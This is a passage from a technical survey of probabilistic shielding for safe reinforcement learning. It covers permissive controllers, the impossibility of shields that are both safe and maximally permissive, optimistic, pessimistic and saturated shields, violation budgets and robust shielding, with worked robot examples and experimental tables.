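Under the multiplicative rule, an agent's risk can also exceed the apparent limit when V_min is positive. In an example by Heck and colleagues, the agent passes through three states. In each of the first two, it can choose a safe action or one with a 0.1 risk of immediate failure, and in the third a risk of 0.1 is unavoidable. V_min is 0.1 in all three states. Taking either risky action alone raises the failure probability to 0.19, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows both. An agent that takes both fails with probability 0.271, although δ = 0.5 might suggest a limit of 0.2.

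This happens because Q_min is calculated as if every later choice will be the safest one. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may lead to a violation with high probability. They describe a more cautious rule that sets a fixed limit on the violation probability under the most dangerous later choices. In Hall, the most dangerous way to continue after any action is to take the shortcut at every opportunity. All three actions then have a violation probability of 1, so any limit below 1 blocks them all.

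The additive rule does bound the risk for runs of limited length. If V_min covers the whole future, each action raises the expected value of V_min by at most ε. The probability that a violation has occurred within n steps is then at most V_min(s₀) + nε, where s₀ is the initial state. To limit the robot's risk to 0.1 over 1,000 steps, the designer would need ε = 0.0001, which blocks even a single shortcut.

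### Lists that are safe in every combination

A permissive controller also lists the allowed actions for each state, but the designer checks all the lists together, which avoids the optimistic assumption about later choices. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) call such a collection of lists a multi-strategy in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, an extended version of a 2014 paper. A multi-strategy is sound if every policy that chooses only from the lists satisfies the specification. Their paper studies games against an opponent, of which MDPs are a special case.

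The robot can keep returning to Hall, so its largest sound list there for ν = 0.1 is {work, go}, the same as under the classical shield. Permissive controllers give the agent more freedom when it cannot repeat a risk indefinitely.

Suppose that on its first trip to Hall the robot passes two crossings, A and then B, and never returns to them. At each crossing it can take a safe detour or a ledge from which it falls with probability 0.1. A classical shield blocks both ledges. An additive shield with ε = 0.1 allows both, and a robot that chooses the ledge at each crossing has a total risk of 0.19. A permissive controller for ν = 0.1 can allow one of them.

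The list of allowed actions has to be the same for every policy. Each ledge is acceptable by itself, but a list that contains both also permits the policy that takes both, which exceeds the risk limit. A list that allows the ledge at A must therefore block the ledge at B, even for a robot that took the detour at A. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) gives a similar example with a limit of 0.3, in which two actions are safe separately but together lead to a violation with probability 0.36.

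Dräger and colleagues choose between such alternatives by assigning a penalty ψ(s, a) to blocking action a in state s. A static penalty adds these values over all states. A dynamic penalty is the worst-case expected sum along a run, so blocking an action in a rarely visited state adds little to it. They look for a sound multi-strategy with the lowest total penalty.

They solve this problem by mixed integer linear programming, which optimises a linear function when some variables must be whole numbers. Let y(s, a) be 1 if the controller allows action a in s and 0 if it does not, and let p(s) be an upper bound between 0 and 1 on the violation probability from s. For static penalties and a limit on violations, the program is

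minimise Σ ψ(s, a) · (1 − y(s, a)), subject to

p(s₀) ≤ ν

p(s) = 1 for every bad state s

Σₐ y(s, a) ≥ 1 for every state s

p(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′) · p(s′) − (1 − y(s, a)) for every s and a, summing over the next states s′.

The last constraint makes p(s) at least as large as the risk of every allowed action. For a blocked action, the right-hand side is at most 0, so the constraint has no effect. If the controller allows both ledges, p(B) is at least 0.1 and p(A) is at least 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19, which exceeds ν. The solver therefore blocks the ledge with the smaller penalty.

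Goals that the agent must reach need additional constraints. Suppose the robot in Hall must reach Charger with probability at least 0.99, and let x(Hall) be a lower bound on that probability. The action work leads only back to Hall, so allowing it only requires x(Hall) ≤ x(Hall), which always holds. The solver could set x(Hall) to 1, although a robot that always works never reaches Charger. Dräger and colleagues prevent this by ranking the states and requiring each allowed action to have a possible next state of lower rank, unless the action earns a reward. Work never leads to a lower-ranked state, so the solver has to block it in Hall.

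A randomised multi-strategy can be less restrictive. On each visit to Hall, it offers go alone with a small probability κ, and both work and go otherwise. Every policy that chooses from these lists reaches Charger with probability one. The static penalty is κ times the penalty for blocking work, so lowering κ always reduces it, but at κ = 0 the guarantee is lost. Dräger and colleagues use a two-state example of this kind to prove that an optimal randomised multi-strategy need not exist.

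### The cost of finding good lists

Choosing which risks to permit resembles the knapsack problem, where the task is to select the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Dräger and colleagues use that problem to prove that permissive controller synthesis is NP-hard, for both kinds of penalty and with or without randomisation. The search is hard because there are so many possible multi-strategies. Checking a given deterministic multi-strategy is easy, since it only requires computing the highest violation probability among the policies it permits.

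The next table compares the time needed to find a single suitable policy with the time two commercial solvers took to find an optimal deterministic multi-strategy. Each solver had a five-minute limit.

| Model | States | Single policy | CPLEX | Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-monitoring app | 23,137 | 0.9 s | 13 s | 48 s |
| Futures investor | 21,593 | 2.2 s | Not finished | 209 s |
| Household energy use | 62,245 | 5.6 s | 34 s | 19 s |
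| Team formation | 96,666 | 0.8 s | 185 s | 4 s |

Model size is a poor predictor of solving time, and neither solver was always faster. A designer can stop early, because the solvers produce a series of sound multi-strategies with decreasing penalties.

In the energy model, the specification limited the probability that a user ignores a rule designed to reduce load at busy times. Lowering this limit from 0.1 to 0.01 increased the optimal penalty from 52 to 186. Designers can compare penalties to see how much freedom a stricter limit removes, although the penalty values have no meaning by themselves.

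### Learning within the lists

Junges and colleagues use permissive controllers to make reinforcement learning safe when the transition probabilities are known but the costs of actions are not. Their method repeats four steps:

1. A solver finds lists that keep the violation probability below the limit for every permitted policy. The lists must exclude all policies found in earlier rounds.
2. The agent explores within these lists using Q-learning and finds the cheapest policy they permit. It records the actual costs of the actions it tries.
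3. The algorithm calculates the lowest expected cost that any policy, safe or unsafe, could have. For actions with unknown costs, it uses a lower bound given in advance.
4. The search ends if the learned policy meets the cost target or matches the bound from step 3. Otherwise, the next round begins.

The repetition is necessary because one set of lists may exclude the best safe policy. It is impractical to describe all safe policies exactly by listing the forbidden combinations of actions. In a chain of 20 states where each action either halves the danger or does nothing, a limit of 0.5¹¹ requires at least eleven halvings. The agent therefore cannot do nothing in any ten states, which gives 184,756 forbidden combinations. Junges and colleagues prove that the number of forbidden combinations can grow exponentially with the number of states.

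The experiments covered three kinds of task. A robot had to avoid a randomly moving janitor, a machine had to stay close to a straight line, and a remote explorer had to avoid going too far without contacting its controller.

| Task | States | Risk limit | Lowest safe cost | Cost after 1 round | Cost after last reported round | Time for computing lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janitor | 625 | 0.1 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 88.6 (round 2) | 2,578 s |
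| Line | 455 | 0.01 | 716.0 | 717.1 | 716.5 (round 13) | 306 s |
| Explorer, small | 823 | 0.08 | 54.5 | 113.3 | 57.3 (round 3) | 105 s |
| Explorer, large | 1,495 | 0.12 | 72.9 | 163.1 | 78.2 (round 7) | 1,319 s |

The first lists were nearly good enough for the janitor and line tasks, but not for the explorer. Proving optimality was also difficult. In the janitor task, the agent found the best safe policy in the first round, but the lower bound stayed at 84. For the explorer, the bound was below 1 because an unsafe policy that never communicates has a cost near zero.

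Counting allowed actions can also overstate the agent's freedom. If the controller blocks one door, a whole wing of a building may become unreachable, and the solver can then allow every action in that wing at no risk. Junges and colleagues saw this in their experiments and suggested counting only reachable states, but they found that constraints to keep particular states reachable slowed the solver drastically.

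The limit applies to each run from the initial state, not to training as a whole. With ν = 0.1, an agent that trains for 100 episodes may cause ten violations on average without breaking the guarantee. A designer who cannot accept this must set a much lower threshold per episode.

### Bounded probability and infinite behaviour

Permissive controllers and strategy templates both describe many policies through conditions on local choices. The difference lies in which policies these conditions can exclude.

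| | Permissive controller | Strategy template |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Violation probability at most ν | Sure or almost-sure satisfaction |
| Required model | Transition probabilities | Possible transitions |
| Conditions | Which actions are allowed in each state | Which actions are allowed, and which must occur infinitely or only finitely often |

A deterministic permissive controller has to block the action work to guarantee that the robot reaches Charger, whereas the live group {go} lets the robot work any finite number of times. At the crossings, the template for G ¬Pit marks both ledges as unsafe, while the permissive controller can allow one of them. That decision depends on exact probabilities. If the chance of a fall is 0.11 instead of 0.1, the controller exceeds the risk threshold. Protecting against such errors requires a model that uses ranges of probabilities.

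In this example, the robot can combine the two methods by following the permissive controller at the crossings and the live group in Hall. It then falls with probability at most 0.1, and if it does not fall, it charges infinitely often with probability one. To combine two permissive controllers, the designer keeps only the actions that both allow. Both limits hold as long as every state still has an action.

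To permit one shortcut from Hall, the designer can add memory to the model, as with the rule about charging between visits to Ledge. Hall becomes two states, one for before the robot has taken the shortcut and one for after. A permissive controller with ν = 0.1 can then allow the shortcut in the first state and block it in the second. With ν = 0.2, the robot may take two shortcuts, for a total risk of 0.19, so the memory has to count to two. When actions carry different risks, counting them is not enough, and the shield has to track the accumulated risk.

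## Keeping the total probability of violation below a threshold

To keep the total risk of a run below a threshold ν, a shield has to track how much risk the agent has already taken. Heck and colleagues define shields with as much memory as possible. At each step, the shield receives the complete history, including the probabilities the agent assigned to its actions at every earlier step. It then either accepts or replaces the probabilities the agent currently proposes. Heck and colleagues prove that even such a shield cannot do for ν > 0 what the classical shield does for ν = 0.

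### Why no shield is both safe and maximally permissive

A shield is safe if every policy, once shielded, violates the rule with probability at most ν. It is maximally permissive if it does not change any policy that already meets the threshold. By the theorem, for every ν strictly between 0 and 1 there is a small MDP in which no shield has both properties.

In an example with ν = 0.5, a fair coin sends the robot to one of two rooms, Left or Right. In each room, the robot can stop, which ends the run safely, or jump, which takes it into Pit.

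| Policy | In Left | In Right | Probability of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | jump | stop | 0.5 |
| B | stop | jump | 0.5 |
| C | jump | jump | 1 |

Suppose that some shield is both safe and maximally permissive, and apply it to policy C.

- If the shield changes C's jump in Left, it also changes A's jump there, because A and C have the same history and propose the same action. But A meets the threshold, so the shield is not maximally permissive.
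- If the shield accepts C's jump in Left, it must change C's jump in Right, since C would otherwise fall with probability 1. It then also changes B's jump in Right, although B meets the threshold.

Both cases contradict the assumption. Whether a jump in Left is acceptable depends on what the policy would have done in Right, and a run that lands in Left contains no information about that, so a longer memory or a faster computer would not help.

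Adding a random step before the coin toss extends the proof to other thresholds. For ν = 0.2, let the run fall immediately with probability 0.1, end safely with probability 0.7 and reach the coin toss with probability 0.2. Jumping in one room brings the total probability of violation to exactly 0.2, while jumping in both brings it to 0.3. The argument fails for ν = 0 because a jump in either room is then unacceptable whatever the policy does in the other.

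Heck and colleagues also describe the obstacle more generally. A shield that accepts two policies must also accept every policy that, on each possible history, has behaved like one of them. Policy C behaves like A whenever the coin lands on Left and like B whenever it lands on Right, so a shield that accepts A and B also accepts C. But a policy that combines two safe policies in this way can be unsafe.

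### Counting the risk along one run

A shield for ν > 0 therefore has to assume something about the branches that the run did not take. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have made the safest possible choices there. It keeps a tally called the incurred risk:

irisk = Σₖ Pr(hₖ) · (Q_min(sₖ, dₖ) − V_min(sₖ)).

Here hₖ is the history up to step k, sₖ is its last state and dₖ is the agent's distribution over actions in that state. Pr(hₖ) is the probability that the run follows this history, given the agent's choices along it. Q_min(sₖ, dₖ) is the average of Q_min over the actions in dₖ. Each term is the risk that one choice adds, multiplied by the probability that the agent reaches that choice.

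The optimistic shield accepts a choice if the tally, including that choice, is at most ν − V_min(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state. Otherwise it restricts the agent to actions that leave V_min unchanged. With ν = 0.2, a robot that always proposes the shortcut incurs a risk of 0.1 the first time and 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09 the second. A third shortcut would bring the total to 0.271, so the shield blocks it.

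This shield never interferes with a policy that meets the threshold, because the incurred risk along any single history is at most the policy's total risk minus V_min(s₀). But it guarantees little safety, only that for every history, some policy within the threshold would have made the same choices along that history. In the coin example, the tally is 0.5 after a jump in either Left or Right, so the shield accepts both.

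The robot can exploit this in Hall, too. Suppose it tosses a fair coin on every visit to choose between work and the shortcut. The first choice adds 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.05 to the tally. Each later choice adds at most half as much as the one before it, because the history becomes at most half as probable. The tally therefore never exceeds 0.1, so a shield with ν = 0.1 never intervenes, even though the robot eventually falls with probability one.

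The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other branches. Let V_max(s) be the highest probability of violation that any policy can cause from s, and let Q_max be the corresponding value for an action or a distribution over actions. The incurred safety is

isafety = Σₖ Pr(hₖ) · (V_max(sₖ) − Q_max(sₖ, dₖ)).

The shield accepts a risky choice only if the incurred safety is at least V_max(s₀) − ν. After that, it accepts every later choice on that run, because even the most dangerous policy that makes the same choices up to that point would stay within the threshold.

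At the two crossings, where each ledge carries a risk of 0.1, V_max is 0.19 at the start. With ν = 0.1, the robot must gain an incurred safety of 0.09 before the shield accepts a ledge. The shield therefore blocks the ledge at A, but it accepts the ledge at B if the robot takes the detour at A, which adds exactly 0.09. In Hall, the robot cannot gain any incurred safety, because whatever it does there, it could still take every later shortcut and fall with probability one. V_max therefore stays at 1, and the pessimistic shield blocks the same actions as the classical one.

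### Saturated shields and how to build them

Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if no other safe shield accepts every policy it accepts and at least one more. In the coin example, a designer can pick any number p between 0 and 1 and accept a jump in Left with probability up to p and in Right with probability up to 1 − p. The total risk is then at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Every p gives a different saturated shield, and the threshold gives no reason to prefer one over another. With p = 1, the shield accepts policy A but not B, and with p = 0 it accepts B but not A.

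Saturated shields always exist, but the general proof uses the axiom of choice and does not provide an algorithm. Heck and colleagues therefore construct shields that start strict and gradually accept more. The offline version learns from a log of the agent's earlier runs, stored as pairs of a history and the choice that the agent made after it:

1. Start with a shield that accepts only actions that leave V_min unchanged.
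2. Take the next pair from the log and provisionally accept this choice after this history, along with the earlier choices that lead there.
3. Compute the highest probability of violation among all policies that the enlarged shield would accept.
4. Keep the addition if this probability is at most ν. Otherwise discard it.

For a robot that always proposes the shortcut, with ν = 0.2, the values in step 3 are 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271. The shield keeps the first two permissions and discards the third. The order of the log also affects the shield. In the coin example, if the log begins with a jump in Left, the shield rejects jumps in Right. For all pairs in the log, the finished shield makes the same decisions as some saturated shield, but it still blocks risky choices that are not in the log.

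The online version needs no log. It begins with the same strict shield and runs the procedure after each episode, using the choices the agent just proposed. It therefore blocks a new risky choice at first but may accept it from the next episode on.

Heck and colleagues prove that updating the shield during an episode is unsafe, although it would be more convenient. Suppose the coin lands on Left and the agent proposes to jump. The shield computes a total risk of 0.5 for this jump and accepts it. If the coin had landed on Right, the shield would have accepted a jump there for the same reason. Each check is correct on its own, but together they let policy C jump in both rooms. The shield must therefore fix which actions it will accept in both rooms before the coin lands.

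| Shield | Keeps every policy within ν | Policies it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Yes | Those that only use actions that leave V_min unchanged |
| Optimistic | No | All policies within ν, and some that exceed it |
| Pessimistic | Yes | Those that earn enough incurred safety before each risky choice |
| Saturated | Yes | A set that no safe shield can extend |
| Offline and online | Yes | A growing set that approaches a saturated one |

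A memoryless variant of the offline shield ignores the history, so if it permits an action in a state, it permits that action on every visit to the state. It needs less data because one log entry applies to many histories, but it cannot permit the shortcut exactly twice.

### Tests on four models

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four models. The first is a corridor with 15 cells, some slippery, and a pit. The second is a power-management problem with 797 states, in which a device has to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. The other two are drone-delivery problems with 1,859 and about 87,000 states. On each model they used three thresholds and ran a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent that had learned to prefer safe choices, and an agent that chose at random.

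All four models have a policy with zero risk, so the multiplicative δ-shield behaves exactly like the classical shield. The additive version is therefore the more informative comparison. The next table shows results for the greedy agent, with each pair of values giving the probability of violation and the share of the agent's choices that the shield accepted. The classical shield's probability of violation was always zero.

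| Model | ν | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.1 | 2% | 0.000, 2% | 0.100, 20% | 0.100, 20% |
| Corridor | 0.2 | 2% | 0.125, 74% | 0.125, 94% | 0.125, 97% |
| Power management | 0.01 | 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.010, 79% | 0.010, 79% |
| Power management | 0.05 | 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.047, 84% | 0.050, 85% |
| Power management | 0.2 | 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.062, 87% | 0.097, 91% |

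In the corridor, the additive shield was too strict. At ν = 0.1 it accepted no more choices than the classical shield, while the online and offline shields accepted ten times as many. At ν = 0.2 the greedy agent needed no shield, since its risk without one was 0.125, but the additive shield still blocked about a quarter of its choices. In power management, the additive shield blocked nothing and let the risk reach 0.479, even when the limit was 0.01. Heck and colleagues observed that on many of the models the additive shield acted either like the classical shield or like no shield.

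The optimistic shield did no better. With the random agent in the corridor, it let the probability of violation reach about 0.73 at every threshold. Because this agent randomises at each step, as the robot with the coin did in Hall, it takes little risk along any single history.

The safe shields also had weaknesses. For the random agent on the smaller drone model, the offline shield accepted 72% of choices at every threshold, the same as the classical shield, even after a million steps of data. This is probably because a random agent rarely repeats a long history, so permissions for exact histories helped little. The memoryless shield accepted 81% at ν = 0.2 with a risk of only 0.027. Memory helped the greedy agent on the same model and threshold, where the offline shield accepted 66% of choices and the memoryless one accepted 24%.

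On the larger drone model with ν = 0.2, the additive shield accepted 92% of the greedy agent's choices, while the offline shield accepted 74%. Although the additive shield is a heuristic, its risk of 0.139 was within the limit. But a designer could have known this only by analysing that particular agent, and a shield should work for any agent.

The figures for the online and optimistic shields come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, while the others come from model checking. The two methods can give very different results. In power management, the optimistic shield accepted practically everything the greedy agent proposed, yet the simulated risk was about 0.16, compared with 0.479 from model checking, probably because many failures happen after step 50. The online shield's proof of safety does not depend on these simulations, but its measured risks may underestimate the risk in longer runs.

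The time and memory the shields need seem manageable for models of this size. With the greedy agent and ν = 0.2, the classical shield handled 2,200 to 2,900 queries per second, the offline shield 1,600 to 2,300 and the online shield 700 to 1,800. These rates include the time for the simulation itself. The offline and online shields are slower because they solve a small linear program for each query, to check whether a proposed distribution is a mixture of distributions they already accept. They used up to about 430 megabytes of memory, compared with less than 14 for the classical shield. Long episodes add the most overhead. On the smaller drone model, the online shield's rate fell from 2,200 queries per second for episodes of 10 steps to 300 for episodes of 200.

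In most cases, the offline shield came close to its final level of permissiveness after 40,000 steps of data.

### Making the violation budget part of the state

Offline and online shields decide in advance how to share the permitted risk between branches. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, leave this decision to the agent. They add a number to each state, the violation budget, which is the probability of violation that the agent may still cause from that point on. The run starts with a budget of ν. At each step the agent chooses two things together: a distribution over actions, and a budget for every possible next state. The shield accepts the combination under two conditions:

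- The budget for each next state s′ is at least V_min(s′), because the agent cannot avoid that much risk.
- The expected next budget is at most the current budget.

For a single action a in state s with budget b, and next budgets b′, the second condition reads

Σ P(s, a, s′) · b′(s′) ≤ b, summing over the next states s′.

Since V_min is 1 in Pit, any action that may lead there has to reserve a budget of 1 for that outcome.

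If the robot is in Hall with ν = 0.2 and takes the shortcut, it arrives on Ledge with its whole budget of 0.2. From there it falls with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to Hall with a budget b′ that must satisfy 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · b′ ≤ 0.2. So b′ can be at most 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111.

| Shortcut | Budget in Hall before | Budget needed on Ledge | Budget in Hall after a safe return |
|---|---|---|---|
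| First | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.111 |
| Second | 0.111 | 0.1 | 0.012 |
| Third | 0.012 | 0.1 | Blocked |

Each budget is a probability conditional on the robot having survived so far. After two safe returns, the robot may take a further risk of 0.012, which is 0.81 · 0.012 ≈ 0.01 measured from the start. Adding the 0.19 for the first two shortcuts gives 0.2.

The robot can use the remainder by randomising. In Hall with a budget of 0.012, it may take the shortcut with probability 0.12 and work otherwise, if it assigns a next budget of 0.1 to Ledge and 0 to Hall. The expected next budget is then 0.12 · 0.1 = 0.012.

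The budget also stops the robot that tosses a coin to choose between work and the shortcut. If the robot always assigns its full budget to whichever state comes next, working leaves the budget unchanged and each safe return from Ledge reduces it as in the table. The robot can then toss the coin only until it has taken two shortcuts.

Safety follows by induction on n, by showing that the probability of entering Pit within n steps from a state with budget b is at most b. For n = 0, this holds because the budget in Pit is 1. For n + 1 steps, the probability is the average, over the next states, of the probability of entering Pit within n steps. By the induction hypothesis, this is at most the average next budget, which is at most b. Letting n go to infinity gives the same bound for the whole run.

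The extra freedom increases the robot's discounted reward. Two immediate shortcuts followed by work earn about 14.0, compared with 12.3 for one shortcut and 10 for none. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, if V_min is exact, an optimal policy for the model with budgets gives a policy for the original problem that is optimal among all policies that meet the threshold. That policy depends only on the current state and budget.

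In practice, an algorithm approximates V_min. Ordinary value iteration starts from zero and approaches V_min from below, so a shield that used its result might let the agent enter a state with less budget than the unavoidable risk there. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore compute an upper bound β for which the agent always has at least one acceptable choice. If some policy has a risk strictly below ν, the best reward under the shield approaches the true optimum as β approaches V_min.

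### Training with a budget

A neural network has a fixed number of outputs, while the number of extreme points of the set of acceptable distributions changes with the state, the budget and its division. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the fact that each extreme point mixes at most two actions. In their implementation, the agent picks a division of the budget and an ordered pair of actions. If the first action fits the budget, the shield uses it alone. If only the second fits, the shield mixes the two, giving the first as much probability as the budget allows. If neither fits, it uses a weighted average of acceptable distributions. For the robot with a budget of 0.012, the pair (shortcut, work) and the division above produce the 12% chance of a shortcut.

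The agent can then learn with a standard algorithm, in this case PPO. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the approach on a media-streaming buffer, four grid worlds and a version of PAC-MAN with one ghost.

| Task | States | ν | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 40 |
| Coloured zones and bombs, fixed | 81 | 0.05 | 100 |
| Coloured zones and bombs, random | 900 | 0.05 | 250 |
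| Bridge over lava, two versions | 400 each | 0.01 | 600 |
| PAC-MAN | About 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

The state count for PAC-MAN leaves out the coins, which do not affect safety.

The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training on every task. On the grid worlds, it reached nearly the highest possible reward. It usually learned slightly more slowly than PPO without a shield, but much more slowly on the bridge task, where it had to find the safe way across or around while the unshielded agent walked straight towards the goal, past the lava.

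It also earned clearly more reward than two standard methods for constrained learning, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO (constrained policy optimisation). Both seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward on all the tasks. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suspected the strict limits were the cause, so they repeated the comparison with ν = 0.5. CPO then solved media streaming and the fixed bomb grid, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. On four of the other tasks, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian did not converge within a million steps.

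The comparison measures the value of a model more than the quality of the learning algorithms, because the shield had the exact transition probabilities that matter for safety, which CPO and PPO-Lagrangian do not use. A comparison with other shields that use the same model would have been more informative. Heck and colleagues cite the budget method as related work but did not include it in their experiments, so it is unclear whether agents collect more reward under budgets or under offline and online shields.

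### How a budget shield can admit every safe policy

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends budgets to models with uncertain probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues claim that the shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe ones. The coin example shows why this claim does not contradict the impossibility theorem.

With ν = 0.5, the robot has a budget of 0.5 when the coin is in the air. Policy A will jump in Left and stop in Right, so it assigns 1 to Left and 0 to Right. Policy B assigns 0 to Left and 1 to Right. Both divisions average 0.5, so the shield accepts them. Policy C would have to assign 1 to both rooms, which averages 1, so the shield rejects it. When the coin lands on Left, A has a budget of 1 and may jump, while a robot that has imitated B has a budget of 0 and may not jump.

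The budget shield therefore produces different outputs for the same sequence of states and actions, because the agents declared different intentions beforehand. The theorem concerns shields whose only inputs are the history and the proposed distribution over actions, so they don't receive a declaration about the other branch.

This explanation requires the agent to divide the budget before the coin lands. If the agent could wait, it could assign 1 to Left after landing on Left and 1 to Right after landing on Right, which would produce policy C. The formal definitions rule this out. In the 2025 construction, an action in the enlarged model consists of a distribution over the original actions and a function that gives a budget for every next state. The model draws the next state only after the agent has chosen both, and then looks up that state's budget in the function. In the 2026 definition,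 the agent also chooses before the next state is drawn. It picks an "auxiliary action" along with its ordinary one, and this auxiliary action also assigns a budget to every state.

The proof that budgets lose no reward shows the same thing by construction. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues turn any safe policy into one for the enlarged model by assigning each next state a budget equal to the policy's probability of violation from there. These budgets always satisfy the two conditions, because each is at least V_min by definition and their average is the policy's current probability of violation.

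The shield is guaranteed to admit every safe policy only if V_min is exact. If the algorithm has computed an upper bound of 0.001 for Hall where the true value is 0, a policy that uses up its entire threshold elsewhere can no longer declare 0 for Hall, and the shield may reject it. The formal result in the 2026 paper therefore concerns reward. For every safe policy, some admitted policy earns at least as much reward, up to an error that disappears when the bound is exact. The result also assumes that any simplified model the shield uses keeps enough information to identify the actual history.

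A saturated shield uses a fixed division of the risk, which works with any agent but may not suit the agent's task. A budget shield lets the agent find the best division during training, but the agent has to output budgets as well as actions. A policy trained without budgets does not do this, so the designer would have to retrain it or calculate its violation probability from every possible next state.

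### Thresholds and liveness

The shields so far in this section enforce rules of the form "never enter Pit", or safety formulas that can be reduced to this form by taking a product with an automaton. The robot's full rule, G ¬Pit ∧ GF Charger, also requires it to visit the charger infinitely often. Given a threshold ν, the designer wants the robot to satisfy both parts with probability at least 1 − ν.

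Finding the best achievable probability is a solved problem. In a finite MDP, the highest probability of satisfying an omega-regular objective equals the highest probability of reaching its almost-sure winning region, computed in the product with the automaton if the objective needs one. This is because, with probability one, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end component. If the run satisfies the objective, a policy can satisfy it with probability one from anywhere in that component by visiting all of its states infinitely often, so the component lies in the almost-sure winning region. Conversely, a policy that reaches this region can satisfy the objective with probability one from then on.

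This suggests defining V_min for the full rule as 1 minus that probability and using budgets as before. The budget conditions still make sense, but the safety proof no longer holds.

In the earlier storeroom example, two exits lead to Hall, and the robot falls with probability 0.01 at the first and 0.3 at the second. Suppose ν = 0.05 and the robot can also wait in the storeroom. The winning region contains Charger and Hall, so V_min for the full rule is 0.01 in the storeroom. The shield rejects the second exit but accepts the first. It also accepts waiting, because the robot stays where V_min is 0.01 and keeps its budget of 0.05. But a robot that waits forever never charges, so it violates the rule with probability one.

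The induction for G ¬Pit worked because every violation ended in a state with a budget of 1, but the waiting robot never enters such a state. A budget limits how much chance of success the robot may lose irreversibly, and waiting loses none. Lowering ν to 0.01 would not help either. The robot can wait one more step and still leave with the same risk, so waiting is then as acceptable as the first exit.

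Strategy templates force progress only inside the winning region, and the storeroom lies outside it. They also rule out the shortcut, so the robot could not use any leftover risk budget.

The two are easy to combine in this example. The first exit becomes a live group in the storeroom, so a robot that keeps waiting there must eventually leave. In Hall, {go} remains a live group, and the budget limits the probability of taking the shortcut. After a safe exit, the budget in Hall is at most (0.05 − 0.01)/0.99, or about 0.04, which allows the shortcut with probability 0.4 but not with certainty. With probability one, a run then either ends in Pit or charges infinitely often, and the probability of ending in Pit is at most 0.05.

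A general construction would have to solve some problems that the example avoids. An algorithm that computes live groups from the graph alone would put both exits into one group, since both can lead to Hall, even though only the first fits within the robot's risk budget. Restricting live groups to the actions with the lowest risk is a better start, because those always fit within the budget. But the wait action is also among them, so the algorithm has to determine which of these actions bring the robot closer to the winning region. The robot may also use leftover budget to leave the region again, perhaps with a smaller probability each time, and a proof would have to show that such excursions cannot undo its progress forever. Neither budget paper attempts this. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues treat the avoidance of unsafe states, and their later work covers LTL safety formulas.

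A deadline for charging avoids the difficulty by turning the rule into a safety property. With a limit of 100 steps, the robot may wait in the storeroom only while it has enough time left to reach Charger. At the last possible moment, waiting one more step would raise V_min to 1, which exceeds the budget, so the shield blocks it and the robot has to take the first exit. The step counter can multiply the number of states by up to 100, and the designer has to know how long the robot can go without charging.

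## Shields when the transition probabilities are unknown

Sure and almost-sure shields require only the list of possible transitions, but a shield for a threshold between 0 and 1 also requires their probabilities, or bounds on them. For example, if the chance of a fall on each shortcut is p, the risk over two shortcuts is 1 − (1 − p)², which stays within a violation budget of ν = 0.2 only if p is at most 0.1056. If an engineer estimates p at 0.1, even a small underestimate could therefore put the true risk over the budget.

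### Estimates that look safer than the truth

The simplest approach is to compute the shield from observed frequencies, as Jansen and colleagues did for the ghosts in PAC-MAN. Suppose the true chance of a fall is 0.12, so taking two shortcuts carries a risk of 0.226. An engineer who watches 100 departures from Ledge has about a one-in-three chance of seeing ten falls or fewer, in which case the shield permits both shortcuts.

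The problem gets worse when the agent can choose among many risky actions. Suppose there are ten ledges, each with a true fall probability of 0.1, and the engineer has seen 20 departures from each. The probability that at least one ledge shows no falls is 73%. The shield estimates that ledge's risk as zero and allows it on every visit, so an agent that earns a reward there will keep returning until it falls.

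In this case, a possible transition is missing from the data, which would also cause errors in a template or a classical shield. More data make such a gap less likely but cannot rule it out. If go has led to Charger 1,000 times out of 1,000, a 95% confidence interval still allows a 0.37% chance that it leads to Pit. If the same holds for every action, the worst-case probability of falling during an infinite run is 1 under every policy, and no shield can guarantee any ν below 1.

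Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the engineer knows which transitions are possible, or that every possible transition has at least a known probability p_min. In the second case, they add up the lower confidence bounds of all observed outcomes of an action. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, they can rule out another outcome, because its probability would bring the total above 1. With p_min = 0.01 and 95% intervals, the action go passes this test after 368 attempts that all end at Charger. The action return on Ledge needs about 14,000 samples, because it has two outcomes and both lower bounds have to be close to the true probabilities.

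### Running the budget against the worst case

Robust shielding, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues published in June 2026, replaces each estimated probability with an interval:

1. Sample every action in every state of a simulator.
2. For each transition, compute an interval that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. The intervals define a robust MDP, in which the distribution for each action may be any member of a given set.
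3. Compute the lowest violation probability that a policy can guarantee whichever distributions in these sets are the true ones.
4. Train the agent with a violation budget that holds for all of these distributions.

Let 𝒫(s, a) be the set for action a in state s. The worst-case version of V_min is 1 in bad states, and elsewhere it is the smallest solution of

V(s) = minₐ max Σ μ(s′) · V(s′), with the maximum over all μ in 𝒫(s, a).

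The budget rule changes in the same way. An action with next budgets b′ fits the current budget b if

max Σ μ(s′) · b′(s′) ≤ b, again over all μ in 𝒫(s, a).

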